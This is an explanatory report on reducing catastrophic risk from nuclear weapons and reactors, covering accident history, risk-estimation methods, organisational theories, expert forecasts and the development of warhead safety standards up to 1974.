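# Reducing catastrophic risk from nuclear weapons and reactors: which interventions worked, and why

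## What could go wrong with nuclear weapons and reactors?

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power reactors both get their energy from splitting atoms, and both can fail in ways that kill or displace very large numbers of people. Since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, governments, laboratories, regulators and companies have introduced many devices, rules, treaties, payments and institutions to lower the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Any of these is called an intervention, whether it is a switch inside a warhead, a treaty, or a grant that pays for better locks on a uranium store.

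*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Jason Weaver's history of warhead safety from inside the US weapons laboratories, reported in 2014 that no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident or without authorisation, and that is still true. It also described bombers that broke up or burned with hydrogen bombs aboard. Reactors have a worse record. Operators lost five reactor cores in total at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). It is hard to settle how much of the clean weapons record is due to the interventions and how much to luck.

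### Chain reactions and bombs

An atom of uranium-235 that absorbs a neutron usually splits. This split, called fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons, each of which may split another atom and so continue a chain reaction. The reaction's course depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady, as in a power reactor running at constant power. If it is above 1, the reaction grows. With *k* = 2, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and after about 80 steps, or roughly a millionth of a second, the chain has split about as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium.

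Few materials can sustain a chain reaction. Two that can are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which forms inside reactors. Uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 percent of natural uranium, cannot, according to *Nuclear Weapons 101*, a primer from Columbia University's K=1 Project. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, requires large, expensive plants. Uranium counts as highly enriched when that share reaches 20 percent. Weapons generally use far higher enrichment, while most power reactors use less than 5 percent, which is too little for a nuclear explosion.

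The lump of metal also has to be big enough, because neutrons escape through its surface. The smallest sufficient amount is called the critical mass, and it shrinks as the metal gets denser. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?*, modern fission weapons surround a ball of uranium or plutonium, called the pit, with chemical explosive. The pit is too small to be critical until the blast squeezes it to a higher density. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion is only the first stage, and its energy sets off fusion, in which light atoms join. The first American test of such a device, in 1952, released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb.

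The chemical explosive in a nuclear weapon is a safety problem because a fire or a crash can set it off. In the milder case, the blast scatters plutonium, which is dangerous to inhale and expensive to clean up, but there is no nuclear explosion. In the worse case, the pit goes critical and the weapon produces some or all of its nuclear yield.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and push *k* below 1. Fission nearly stops within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep heating the fuel as they decay. According to the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this decay heat starts at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's power before shutdown, then falls to about 2 percent within an hour and 1 percent within a day. A reactor that had been producing 1,000 megawatts of heat would still produce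 10 megawatts the next day, enough to boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour.

So somebody has to keep water moving over the fuel for days and weeks, and nearly all the systems that do it need electricity. At Fukushima the reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. The tsunami began to arrive 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded most of those generators along with pumps, batteries and switchboards, as the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts. Three cores overheated and melted with the chain reaction long since over. (Chernobyl went differently. There the chain reaction itself ran out of control.)

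Several barriers stand between the fuel and the public. In the Fukushima type of reactor, according to a special committee of the American Nuclear Society, these are the fuel rod, the steel pressure vessel with its piping, and the containment building with its own cooling and venting systems. A core can therefore melt without causing a public disaster, as happened at Three Mile Island, where the containment held most of the radioactivity. At Fukushima, the long loss of power caused the containment to fail too.

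Engineers express the danger as a core damage frequency, the estimated number of times per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) that a reactor's fuel would overheat and be seriously damaged. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes core damage from core melt, which comes later and is worse. At Three Mile Island, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered.

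Analysts estimate how often reactor cores are damaged in two ways. The first is to divide the number of accidents so far by the reactor-years of operation. Estimates of this kind published after Fukushima ranged from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The second way is probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and multiply the probabilities of the failures in each one. For 61 American reactors, the median from such studies was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or an average of one damaged core every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. Siu and colleagues object that simple counting treats old and new reactors as interchangeable. The objection is fair, especially for the 1-in-500 figure, which covers only certain boiling water reactors and counts the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent events. Probabilistic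 risk assessment is also limited, because it can include only the sequences that analysts have thought of.

### Seven routes to catastrophe

1. Accidental detonation. A crash, a fire or a short circuit sets off a weapon that nobody meant to use. The interventions here are mostly matters of warhead design, such as switches and barriers that keep stray electricity away from the detonators, and explosives that tolerate fire and impact.
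2. Unauthorised use. Somebody with access to a weapon (a crew member, an officer, an allied soldier, a thief) fires it without an order from the top. Coded locks and rules that no one may be alone with a weapon are the usual precautions.
3. War begun by mistake. Leaders launch because they wrongly believe that an attack is under way. Hotlines, better warning systems and lower states of alert all aim to give them more time or better information.
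4. Deliberate war. Leaders know what they are doing and do it anyway. No lock or hotline helps much here. Governments have relied on deterrence, and on arms control treaties that cap or cut the arsenals.
5. Spread of weapons to more states. Each new nuclear state adds leaders who could start a war and weapons that could go astray. Against this there are the non-proliferation treaty, export controls, promises of protection to allies, and safeguards, meaning the accounting and inspection that would reveal a diversion of nuclear material to weapons.
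6. Theft of material. A group that stole enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium would have got past the hardest step in making a bomb. Guards and inventories are the basic defence. Richer states have also paid poorer ones to secure their stocks or give them up.
7. Reactor meltdown with a release of radioactivity. This has drawn the widest mix of interventions: licensing, design rules, risk assessment, inspection by staff from other plants, and laws on who pays after an accident.

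One route to catastrophe can lead to another. In 1959 engineers at Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, warned that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. Interventions can also conflict. Weaver describes what specialists call the always/never problem: a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise, but every switch that prevents an accident is another part that might fail in a war. Armed services that saw deterrence as the main protection against deliberate war therefore had a serious reason to resist safety devices.

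### Who was responsible

For three decades the main nuclear agency in the United States was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member panel that Congress set up in 1946 to run a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010), who were staff historians at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), judge that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry. In their account, the AEC's early rules reflected the best knowledge of the time, but getting reactors built seemed more urgent. Congress broke up the AEC in the 1970s. The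 NRC took over protecting the public, and the weapons work eventually went to the Department of Energy.

The AEC owned the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California designed the nuclear explosives. Sandia, in Albuquerque, designed most of the rest of the weapon, including the electrical system that arms and fires it. The Defense Department and the armed services stored, carried and would have used the finished weapons. The most important user was the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and later its long-range missiles.

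By 1952 the civilian and military sides were disputing how to divide their responsibilities, and in January 1953 they signed an agreement on developing and producing weapons. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, notes that neither this agreement nor a companion memorandum on missiles dealt with safety, security or control. There seemed to be little need at the time, because crews were not supposed to install the nuclear core in peacetime, so an accidental nuclear explosion was a concern only in wartime. Both documents were still in force, essentially unchanged, when Stevens wrote. He spent three decades at Sandia and takes its side in most quarrels with the Pentagon, but his sympathies don't affect whether the documents omitted these subjects. In practice, the omission left the service that flew a bomb responsible for the cockpit equipment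 that supplied it with electricity, and Sandia responsible for the switch that the electricity would close.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs the safeguards inspections. In the Soviet Union, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building made the warheads and was heavily involved with the reactors, while a directorate of the Defence Ministry was responsible for finished weapons.

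### Why the late 1950s were different

Early American bombs had a crude but reliable safeguard. Crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosive and inserted it only when preparing a strike, sometimes after take-off. The batteries were also kept separate because they lasted less than a month once installed. Weaver counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents over the following decade. When the core was out, a crash could set off the chemical explosive but not cause a nuclear explosion.

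The sealed-pit weapon, which came into production around 1957, removed that protection. Its fissile core sits permanently inside the explosive, so the weapon is always complete. Permanently installed long-life batteries arrived at about the same time. According to Stevens, one could no longer clearly tell a peacetime weapon from a wartime one. Sealed weapons were ready at once, and crews no longer had to handle radioactive cores. But safety now depended on switches, which a person or an accident could close at the wrong moment.

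Senior officials were confident about the switches. In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and that August a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, was more cautious. He noted that Eisenhower's earlier reassurances to the British prime minister had not taken the new design into account, and that even a non-nuclear blast could spread plutonium and force an evacuation. Accidents in Spain and Greenland in the 1960s did spread plutonium.

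Meanwhile the weapons were moving around more. SAC wanted part of its force "on continual alert status fully armed", and it began keeping some loaded bombers in the air around the clock to protect them from a surprise attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, named after that operation, counts 25 nuclear weapons accidents involving Air Force planes between 1950 and 1968. According to the Department of Defense's own list, most weapon accidents involving aircraft happened on transport flights or airborne alert. A complete bomb is much more likely to be in a fire or collision aboard a plane that refuels in flight day after day than in a guarded bunker.

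Deploying nuclear weapons overseas increased both their number and the number of people near them. George Vest, a political adviser at the US European Command, warned in March 1958 that accidents would become more likely as stockpiles in Western Europe grew. Allied troops were about to start training on American weapons based in their countries, which raised the question of deliberate misuse. In response, a 1961 Sandia report recommended coded controls and a rule that no single person should have access to a weapon (National Security Archive, 2022).

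The laboratories' first joint survey of the whole problem came out in February 1959, six months after Eisenhower heard that the risk approached zero. Its main author seems to have been Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia. He thought absolute safety was impossible for any weapon that had to be ready for use, and called the work "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Excluding human error, he put the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million. Nobody had nearly enough experience with sealed-pit weapons to check that figure.

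## How can anyone tell whether a precaution worked?

Nobody can check Carlson's figure today either. No nuclear weapon has gone off by accident in the 81 years since 1945. Excellent precautions would produce that record, but mediocre precautions and some luck would fairly often produce it too. It is hard to tell whether a particular switch or treaty lowered the risk, because the risk is already small and nobody can observe it directly.

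### What 81 clean years rule out

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the chance of an event that has not happened yet. Suppose an accident has the same small chance *p* of happening every year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years in a row without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 1 in 20. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude that a procedure was safe because they had not yet had a disaster with it.

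For accidental nuclear detonations, *n* is 81 and the limit is about 3.7 percent a year. The record is evidence against higher rates, but very weak evidence about lower ones. If the true rate had been 1 percent a year, or about one detonation a century, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would still have been about 44 percent. Counting weapon-years instead of years doesn't lower the limit. Ten thousand weapons kept for 81 years make 810,000 weapon-years, which gives a much smaller limit per weapon, but multiplying that by 10,000 weapons gives 3.7 percent a year again.

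Detecting an improvement is harder still. If the risk was 1 percent a year until 1990 and better warheads then cut it to 0.1 percent, the chance of a clean record would be about 64 percent for the first 45 years and 96 percent for the next 36. Both periods would most likely be clean, so the record would show no sign of the tenfold gain in safety.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that upper limits like the 3.7 percent can backfire when people use them as cautious estimates in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead. For nuclear weapons, that information includes the accidents that stopped short of a nuclear explosion and how many safeguards were still working in each.

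### Counting melted reactors

Reactors have at least failed often enough that we can estimate a failure rate. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* reports more than 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, and the IAEA listed 417 reactors in July 2026. The rate still depends heavily on which events are counted as failures.

| What counts as an event | Events | Rate per reactor-year | Average gap with 417 reactors |
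|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents as the industry association defines them (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 24 years |
| Core-melt accidents (the same two and Three Mile Island) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 16 years |
| Melted reactors (Fukushima counts three times) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 10 years |
| Any event that damaged a core (Fukushima counts once) | 10 | 1 in 1,900 | 5 years |

The last row uses the wider count from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, which covers about 19,000 reactor-years through 2021.

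Counting accidents better indicates how often the world will face a nuclear emergency, while counting each damaged reactor matches the definition of core damage frequency, which applies to one reactor at a time. Either way, there are too few events to estimate the rate precisely. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) counted the same five reactors over 15,000 reactor-years and found that the true rate could plausibly lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The US estimate rests on one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, and Siu and colleagues put its 90 percent range at roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250.

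Plant risk studies give lower figures, with a median for American reactors of about 1 in 20,000 a year. If that rate had applied everywhere since the 1950s, we would expect about one core to have been lost by now. The chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8 percent, which is unlikely but plausible. The chance of losing five or more reactors would have been about 0.4 percent, but this is weaker evidence against the studies than it seems because, like the 1-in-500 estimate, it treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent.

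Part of the gap arises because the world count mixes unlike reactors, a practice Siu and colleagues object to. The count includes a Soviet design that no American utility ever ran, and many years of operation before the repairs that followed Three Mile Island. Siu and colleagues still accept that analysts should recheck their models when the two methods give very different results.

Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that 30 percent of the notable American near misses between 2000 and 2010 involved something missing from the NRC's own risk models. Published error ranges usually cover uncertainty about the inputs, such as how often a pump fails, but not the chance that the model itself is wrong. American reactors are probably safer than the historical world average, but published estimates of their risk are probably still somewhat low.

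A falling risk estimate can also be misleading. Studies from the mid-1990s implied about one core damage accident a century across 100 American reactors, and later studies implied half that rate. Siu and colleagues attribute some of that drop to improvements to the plants and some to changes in the modelling.

### Learning from accidents that stopped short

For every reactor core that has melted, there have been many precursors, which are events that removed some but not all of the barriers to core damage. A precursor may be a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, or a hidden weakness, such as an emergency pump that would not have started if needed. One example is Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, where the meltdowns happened. The same tsunami flooded Daini, but one of its four outside power lines survived and the operators kept all the cores cool.

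Analysts score each precursor by entering the failures that occurred into the plant's risk model and calculating the probability that the remaining parts would have failed too. They add up the scores and divide by the reactor-years of operation to estimate how often core damage occurs. Suppose 100 reactor-years produced no core damage, but did produce one event with a 1-in-100 chance of it and ten events with a 1-in-1,000 chance. The scores add up to 0.02, so the estimated core damage frequency is 0.02 divided by 100, or 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year.

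The NRC published its first large study of this kind in June 1982, covering 1969 to 1979. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2017), analysts screened about 19,400 event reports from plant owners, chose 529 for detailed review, identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. They ranked Three Mile Island first and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama second. Wheatley and colleagues report that the resulting core damage frequency was 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 430. That is nearly fifty times the median in the later plant studies.

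The NRC scored Three Mile Island as certain core damage because the core was damaged. Wheatley and colleagues object that this overcounts the accident, because the relief valve that stuck open might have closed under the same conditions. If a near miss counts as a fraction of an accident because it could have ended worse, an accident that could have been avoided should also count as somewhat less than one.

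The industry objected much more broadly. It analysed the same 52 events and agreed with the NRC only about Three Mile Island. Its figure for Browns Ferry was less than 1 percent of the NRC's. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, calculates that the industry's figures for the ten worst events averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's. For ten serious safety violations since 2000, he puts the average at 12.7 percent, and he concludes that the gap had hardly narrowed.

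That comparison is unfair to the later studies because the 11.8 percent includes Three Mile Island, which both sides put at 100 percent. The other nine average about 2 percent, so the disagreement shrank from roughly fiftyfold to roughly eightfold in the later studies. Eightfold is still a lot for two sides assessing the same broken equipment. Plant owners have an obvious interest in the lower figure, but no later event can show who was right about a particular fire or power failure, because it happened only once.

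Precursors are most useful for following a trend, since there are far more of them than accidents. Wheatley and colleagues used them to trace a steep fall in the American core damage rate after Three Mile Island. Such a trend depends on consistent reporting, though, because a plant that stops reporting small faults will appear to be getting safer. Weapon accidents are harder to score this way because there are dozens of them rather than thousands, much of the evidence is secret, and specialists still disagree about how close one of the bombs that fell near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 came to a nuclear explosion.

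### Perrow, the Berkeley group and Sagan

A near miss can look like a barrier that held or like several that failed. In the 1980s, sociologists and political scientists built opposing theories on these two interpretations.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, set out the pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He argued that small failures will eventually combine into a disaster, however careful the staff are, in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

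According to Perrow's theory, every backup adds parts and connections to a system, so it can create new ways to fail. Perrow also argued that operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, while a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, and he doubted that any organisation could manage both.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant because people there did dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. The group attributed this record to ample backups, constant training, a habit of learning from small mistakes, and leaders who put safety first. In an emergency, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. The group's explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

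The theories disagree about whether backups make a system safer and whether organisations learn from near misses. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both questions in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using archives and interviews on the American nuclear forces. He considered these forces a hard test for Perrow's theory because Strategic Air Command (SAC) was disciplined and well funded, drilled constantly, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

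Sagan found many more close calls than the official history suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Air Force carried out a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from Vandenberg, in California, after crews had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. Soviet observers could have misread the launch as an attack. His most telling case is a bomber that SAC kept circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup, so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one of them had exploded and destroyed the radar, it would have looked very much like the Soviet attack that the bomber was there to confirm or rule out.

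Sagan found less learning than the Berkeley group's theory would predict. Commanders had careers and budgets to protect, and they often blamed an individual, kept the incident secret or described it as proof that the system worked. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never promised accident-free operation and that Sagan was attacking a straw man. The reply has some force. Sagan's method is also limited, because anyone who searches archives for near misses will find them, and a list of near misses doesn't show how often they happen. But the Thule crash shows that a safety measure can create a new danger, so anyone assessing a precaution has to look for harm as well as benefit.

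### Asking the experts

Equipment data and accident counts don't help much in estimating the risk of nuclear war, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It covered 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Between March and August 2024, they answered one questionnaire on risks and another on policies, spending a median of nine hours on the two and writing out their reasons.

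The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. The median superforecaster said 1 percent, and a sample of 401 members of the public said 10 percent. Spread over 21 years, the expert and superforecaster medians come to roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. Both are far below the 3.7 percent a year that the historical record can rule out, so the record cannot yet show which group is closer to the truth.

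Participants then estimated how much each of six policies would cut the risk. They were told to count only the effect of the policy itself and not, for example, any earlier improvement in relations that a new treaty might reflect.

| Policy | Cut in risk, median expert | Cut in risk, median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
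| "Failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Shared risk assessment for AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
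| All six together | 50% | 42% |

Eight percent of the experts and 11 percent of the superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would raise the risk, because it could slow decisions in a crisis and weaken deterrence. Neither group's median forecast of catastrophe changed when they assumed that a weapon would detonate accidentally by 2030. About 15 percent of participants would have lowered their forecasts, because they thought such a shock would alert governments to the danger. The Belfer Center posted the abstract of a later article version, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, for a Harvard seminar in October 2025. The abstract gives the same two medians and again puts the crisis network first.

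These figures are informed opinions, not measurements of what the policies would do. Williams and colleagues point out that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. They recruited few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, and they advise against using the results to work out cost-effectiveness. Such forecasts are also hard to score. In a 2005 survey that they cite, 79 security specialists gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but even if the forecast was right, there was an 80 percent chance of that outcome.

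Discussion does not seem to close the gap between the two groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate tournament on threats to human survival, in which four months of paid debate barely brought specialists and superforecasters closer together. Narrower questions don't produce agreement either. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) gave 36 experts detailed crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, and asked for the chance of each step from first deaths to all-out nuclear war. For one Chinese scenario, the answers differed by a factor of 10²⁰. The experts agreed more about where prevention might help. Many expected an adversary to put its nuclear forces on alert before 100 people had died, so preventing early alerts is a promising target even for people who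 strongly disagree about the overall risk.

### Four tests

Since neither the record nor expert opinion can settle the matter alone, it makes sense to ask four more modest questions about each intervention.

1. Did anyone adopt it? A lock in a laboratory protects nothing, and neither does a treaty that the relevant states never joined. The useful evidence is how many weapons, reactors or countries the measure reached, and how long that took.
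2. Did it act in real events? This is usually the most direct evidence available. Failures count as well as successes: containment worked at Three Mile Island and failed at Fukushima.
3. Did near misses fall afterwards? The fall has to be per flight, per weapon or per reactor-year, because fewer flights will produce fewer crashes whatever the equipment is like. The reporting also has to have stayed about as honest as it was before.
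4. Can a rival cause explain the fall? SAC stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert after the Thule crash. Accidents involving such flights would have ended in 1968 even if nobody had ever redesigned a warhead.

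## How were warheads made safe against accidents, and why did it take two decades?

In 1968 the Pentagon set a numerical standard for how safe new nuclear weapons had to be in a crash or a fire, and by 1972 engineers at Sandia had worked out how to meet it. Yet until June 1990, American bombers stood alert with older weapons that fell far short of that standard. Most of the delay came after 1972, in a long dispute over weapons already in service.

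### Three bomber crashes

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons (equivalent to four million tons of TNT). One fell freely and broke apart when it hit the ground. The other behaved much as if a crew had dropped it on a target. According to Sandia accident reports that the National Security Archive posted in 2022, the aircraft pulled out the bomb's safing pins as it came apart, the parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming steps on the way down. It did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe".

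Sandia later concluded that this switch was all that "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The switch worked at Goldsboro, but Charlie Burks, a Sandia engineer, knew of thirty-odd other incidents in which somebody or something had operated a switch of this kind by accident.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling near Palomares, on the coast of Spain, killing seven of the eleven men aboard the two planes. Searchers found one of the four bombs on land and raised another from the sea in April. The chemical explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over farmland. Stevens reports that the clean-up crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. In the Thule crash two years later, the explosive in all four bombs went off, and crews spent four months clearing contaminated ice and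 debris.

None of these six explosions became nuclear, because the bombs had a property called one-point safety. A nuclear weapon of this type works only if its explosive goes off evenly all around the pit. A fire or an impact normally sets off the explosive at a single point, and the lopsided blast destroys the pit without squeezing it enough. Palomares and Thule are therefore evidence that one-point safety works, though it does not contain the plutonium. It would not have helped at Goldsboro if the last switch had closed, because the bomb's own firing system would have set off the explosive evenly.

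### The standards of 1968

The crashes pointed to two ways an accident might cause a nuclear explosion. The explosive could detonate at a single point and still produce a nuclear yield, or the electrical system could fire the weapon as it would in war. In the spring of 1968 the Pentagon set a numerical limit for each.

Designers already had to keep the nuclear yield from an explosion starting at one point below the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive. People generally took this to mean a failure rate of no more than one in a million. But for one particular starting point, the chance of a larger yield turned out to be about one in a thousand. Defenders argued that an accident would probably not start the explosion at exactly that point. If the chance of it starting there was also one in a thousand, the combined chance would be one in a million. Stevens distrusts such calculations because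 the errors in two rough guesses carry over into the product. The definition the Pentagon adopted in April 1968 avoids this problem by requiring that the chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million wherever the explosion starts.

The limits for the electrical system came from Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's channel to the AEC. A typical requirement of the time capped the chance of a premature detonation at one in a million, but did not specify whether this applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. If it applied per weapon, the total risk for a stockpile of about 10,000 would be 10,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 100. Stevens thought no official could have accepted that risk. The Walske criteria, issued on 14 March 1968, set separate limits for everyday conditions and accidents.

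| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear detonation | What that adds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in 1 billion per warhead lifetime | 1 in 100,000 for a stockpile of 10,000 |
| Crash, fire or other accident | 1 in 1 million per warhead exposed | About 1 in 80,000 for a bomber with 12 weapons |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 for a salvo of 100 warheads |

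Because the accident limit applies to each exposed warhead, the total risk also depends on how many warheads the services expose. With a thousand exposures, the limit would allow a total risk of up to 1 in 1,000.

These figures were as hard to check as Carlson's in 1959. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser counts 23 weapons that had been through fires in accidents without detonating. By the rule of three, that record rules out only a detonation chance above 13 percent per weapon. To support a figure of one in a million the same way, Sandia would have had to expose three million weapons to fire without a detonation.

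The new criteria applied to future designs, and Stevens quotes Walske as expecting them to add nothing to cost or development time. That probably helps explain why they were adopted so smoothly. Two years earlier, after Palomares, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller had made a much more disruptive proposal. It wanted the laboratories to study a mechanical safety device and, if the device proved feasible, to retrofit every nuclear bomb with it, but no such retrofit followed.

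### Designing for accidents nobody has foreseen

In 1968 Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under Stevens, with about half a dozen engineers and two years of funding. As he understood it, they would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or go back to other work.

One early idea was a bomb tough enough to survive almost any crash with its explosive intact. The engineers found it would have to be several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, and Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it. The same project produced a more useful device, a switch that responded only to a particular train of electrical pulses.

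Meanwhile, a group under Stan Spray burned, crushed and overheated weapon parts to see how they behaved. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that earlier designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart in an accident, or that a short circuit to ground would leave the bomb a dud. Spray's group found that parts behaved unpredictably. For example, a circuit board that normally insulates could char and conduct, giving stray electricity a new path to the firing system.

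The resulting design standard, enhanced nuclear detonation safety, rests on three principles. Isolation means putting the parts essential to a nuclear explosion behind barriers that keep out any electricity able to operate them. The barriers include switches, called strong links, that let a genuine order through but otherwise stay locked, and that can withstand a severe accident.

Incompatibility concerns the signal that opens those switches. Many older weapons responded to ordinary direct current, which damaged aircraft wiring might supply. A strong link needs a distinctive pattern that a short circuit or a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to reproduce. The Goldsboro accident showed why weapons needed a signal that indicated human intent, because the bomb's sensors responded to falling from a broken aircraft much as they would in a real attack.

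No barrier survives everything, so inoperability is also necessary. Designers choose a part that the weapon needs to detonate and make it a weak link, which fails permanently before the barriers do. In a worsening fire, the weapon becomes inoperable before electricity can get past the barriers. Donnell says the weak link should depend on basic physical properties, such as a melting temperature, so that engineers can be confident about which part fails first.

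To design warheads this way, Sandia's engineers had to ensure that the weak link would fail before the barriers under any plausible combination of heat, impact and stray current. They still had to meet Walske's numbers, but they did not need the complete list of possible accidents that a probabilistic risk assessment depends on.

These principles do not stop the chemical explosive from going off and spreading plutonium. Insensitive high explosive greatly reduces that risk because it is very unlikely to detonate in a fire or crash. It would probably have prevented the explosions at Palomares, and Sandia and Los Alamos recommended it in 1972. But it releases less energy for its weight, so a warhead needs more of it. It can also still burn, so some newer weapons have a fire-resistant pit, meant to contain the plutonium even when it melts.

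### The Fowler letter

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of Spray's results and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He wanted to retrofit four types of bomb with the new safety system.

Peurifoy's own laboratory, Sandia, was the first to turn down his plan. In February 1974 a colleague presented it to Sandia's top managers, whose reactions, according to Stevens, ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a retrofit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, took the plan to General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's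 weapons programme, but Graves took no action after hearing them out.

In a letter to Graves dated 15 November 1974, Fowler recommended that the government retire or retrofit seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and replace four more types with new ones. In the meantime, he wanted the secretary of defense to know about the risk and the services to limit alert duty with these weapons to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

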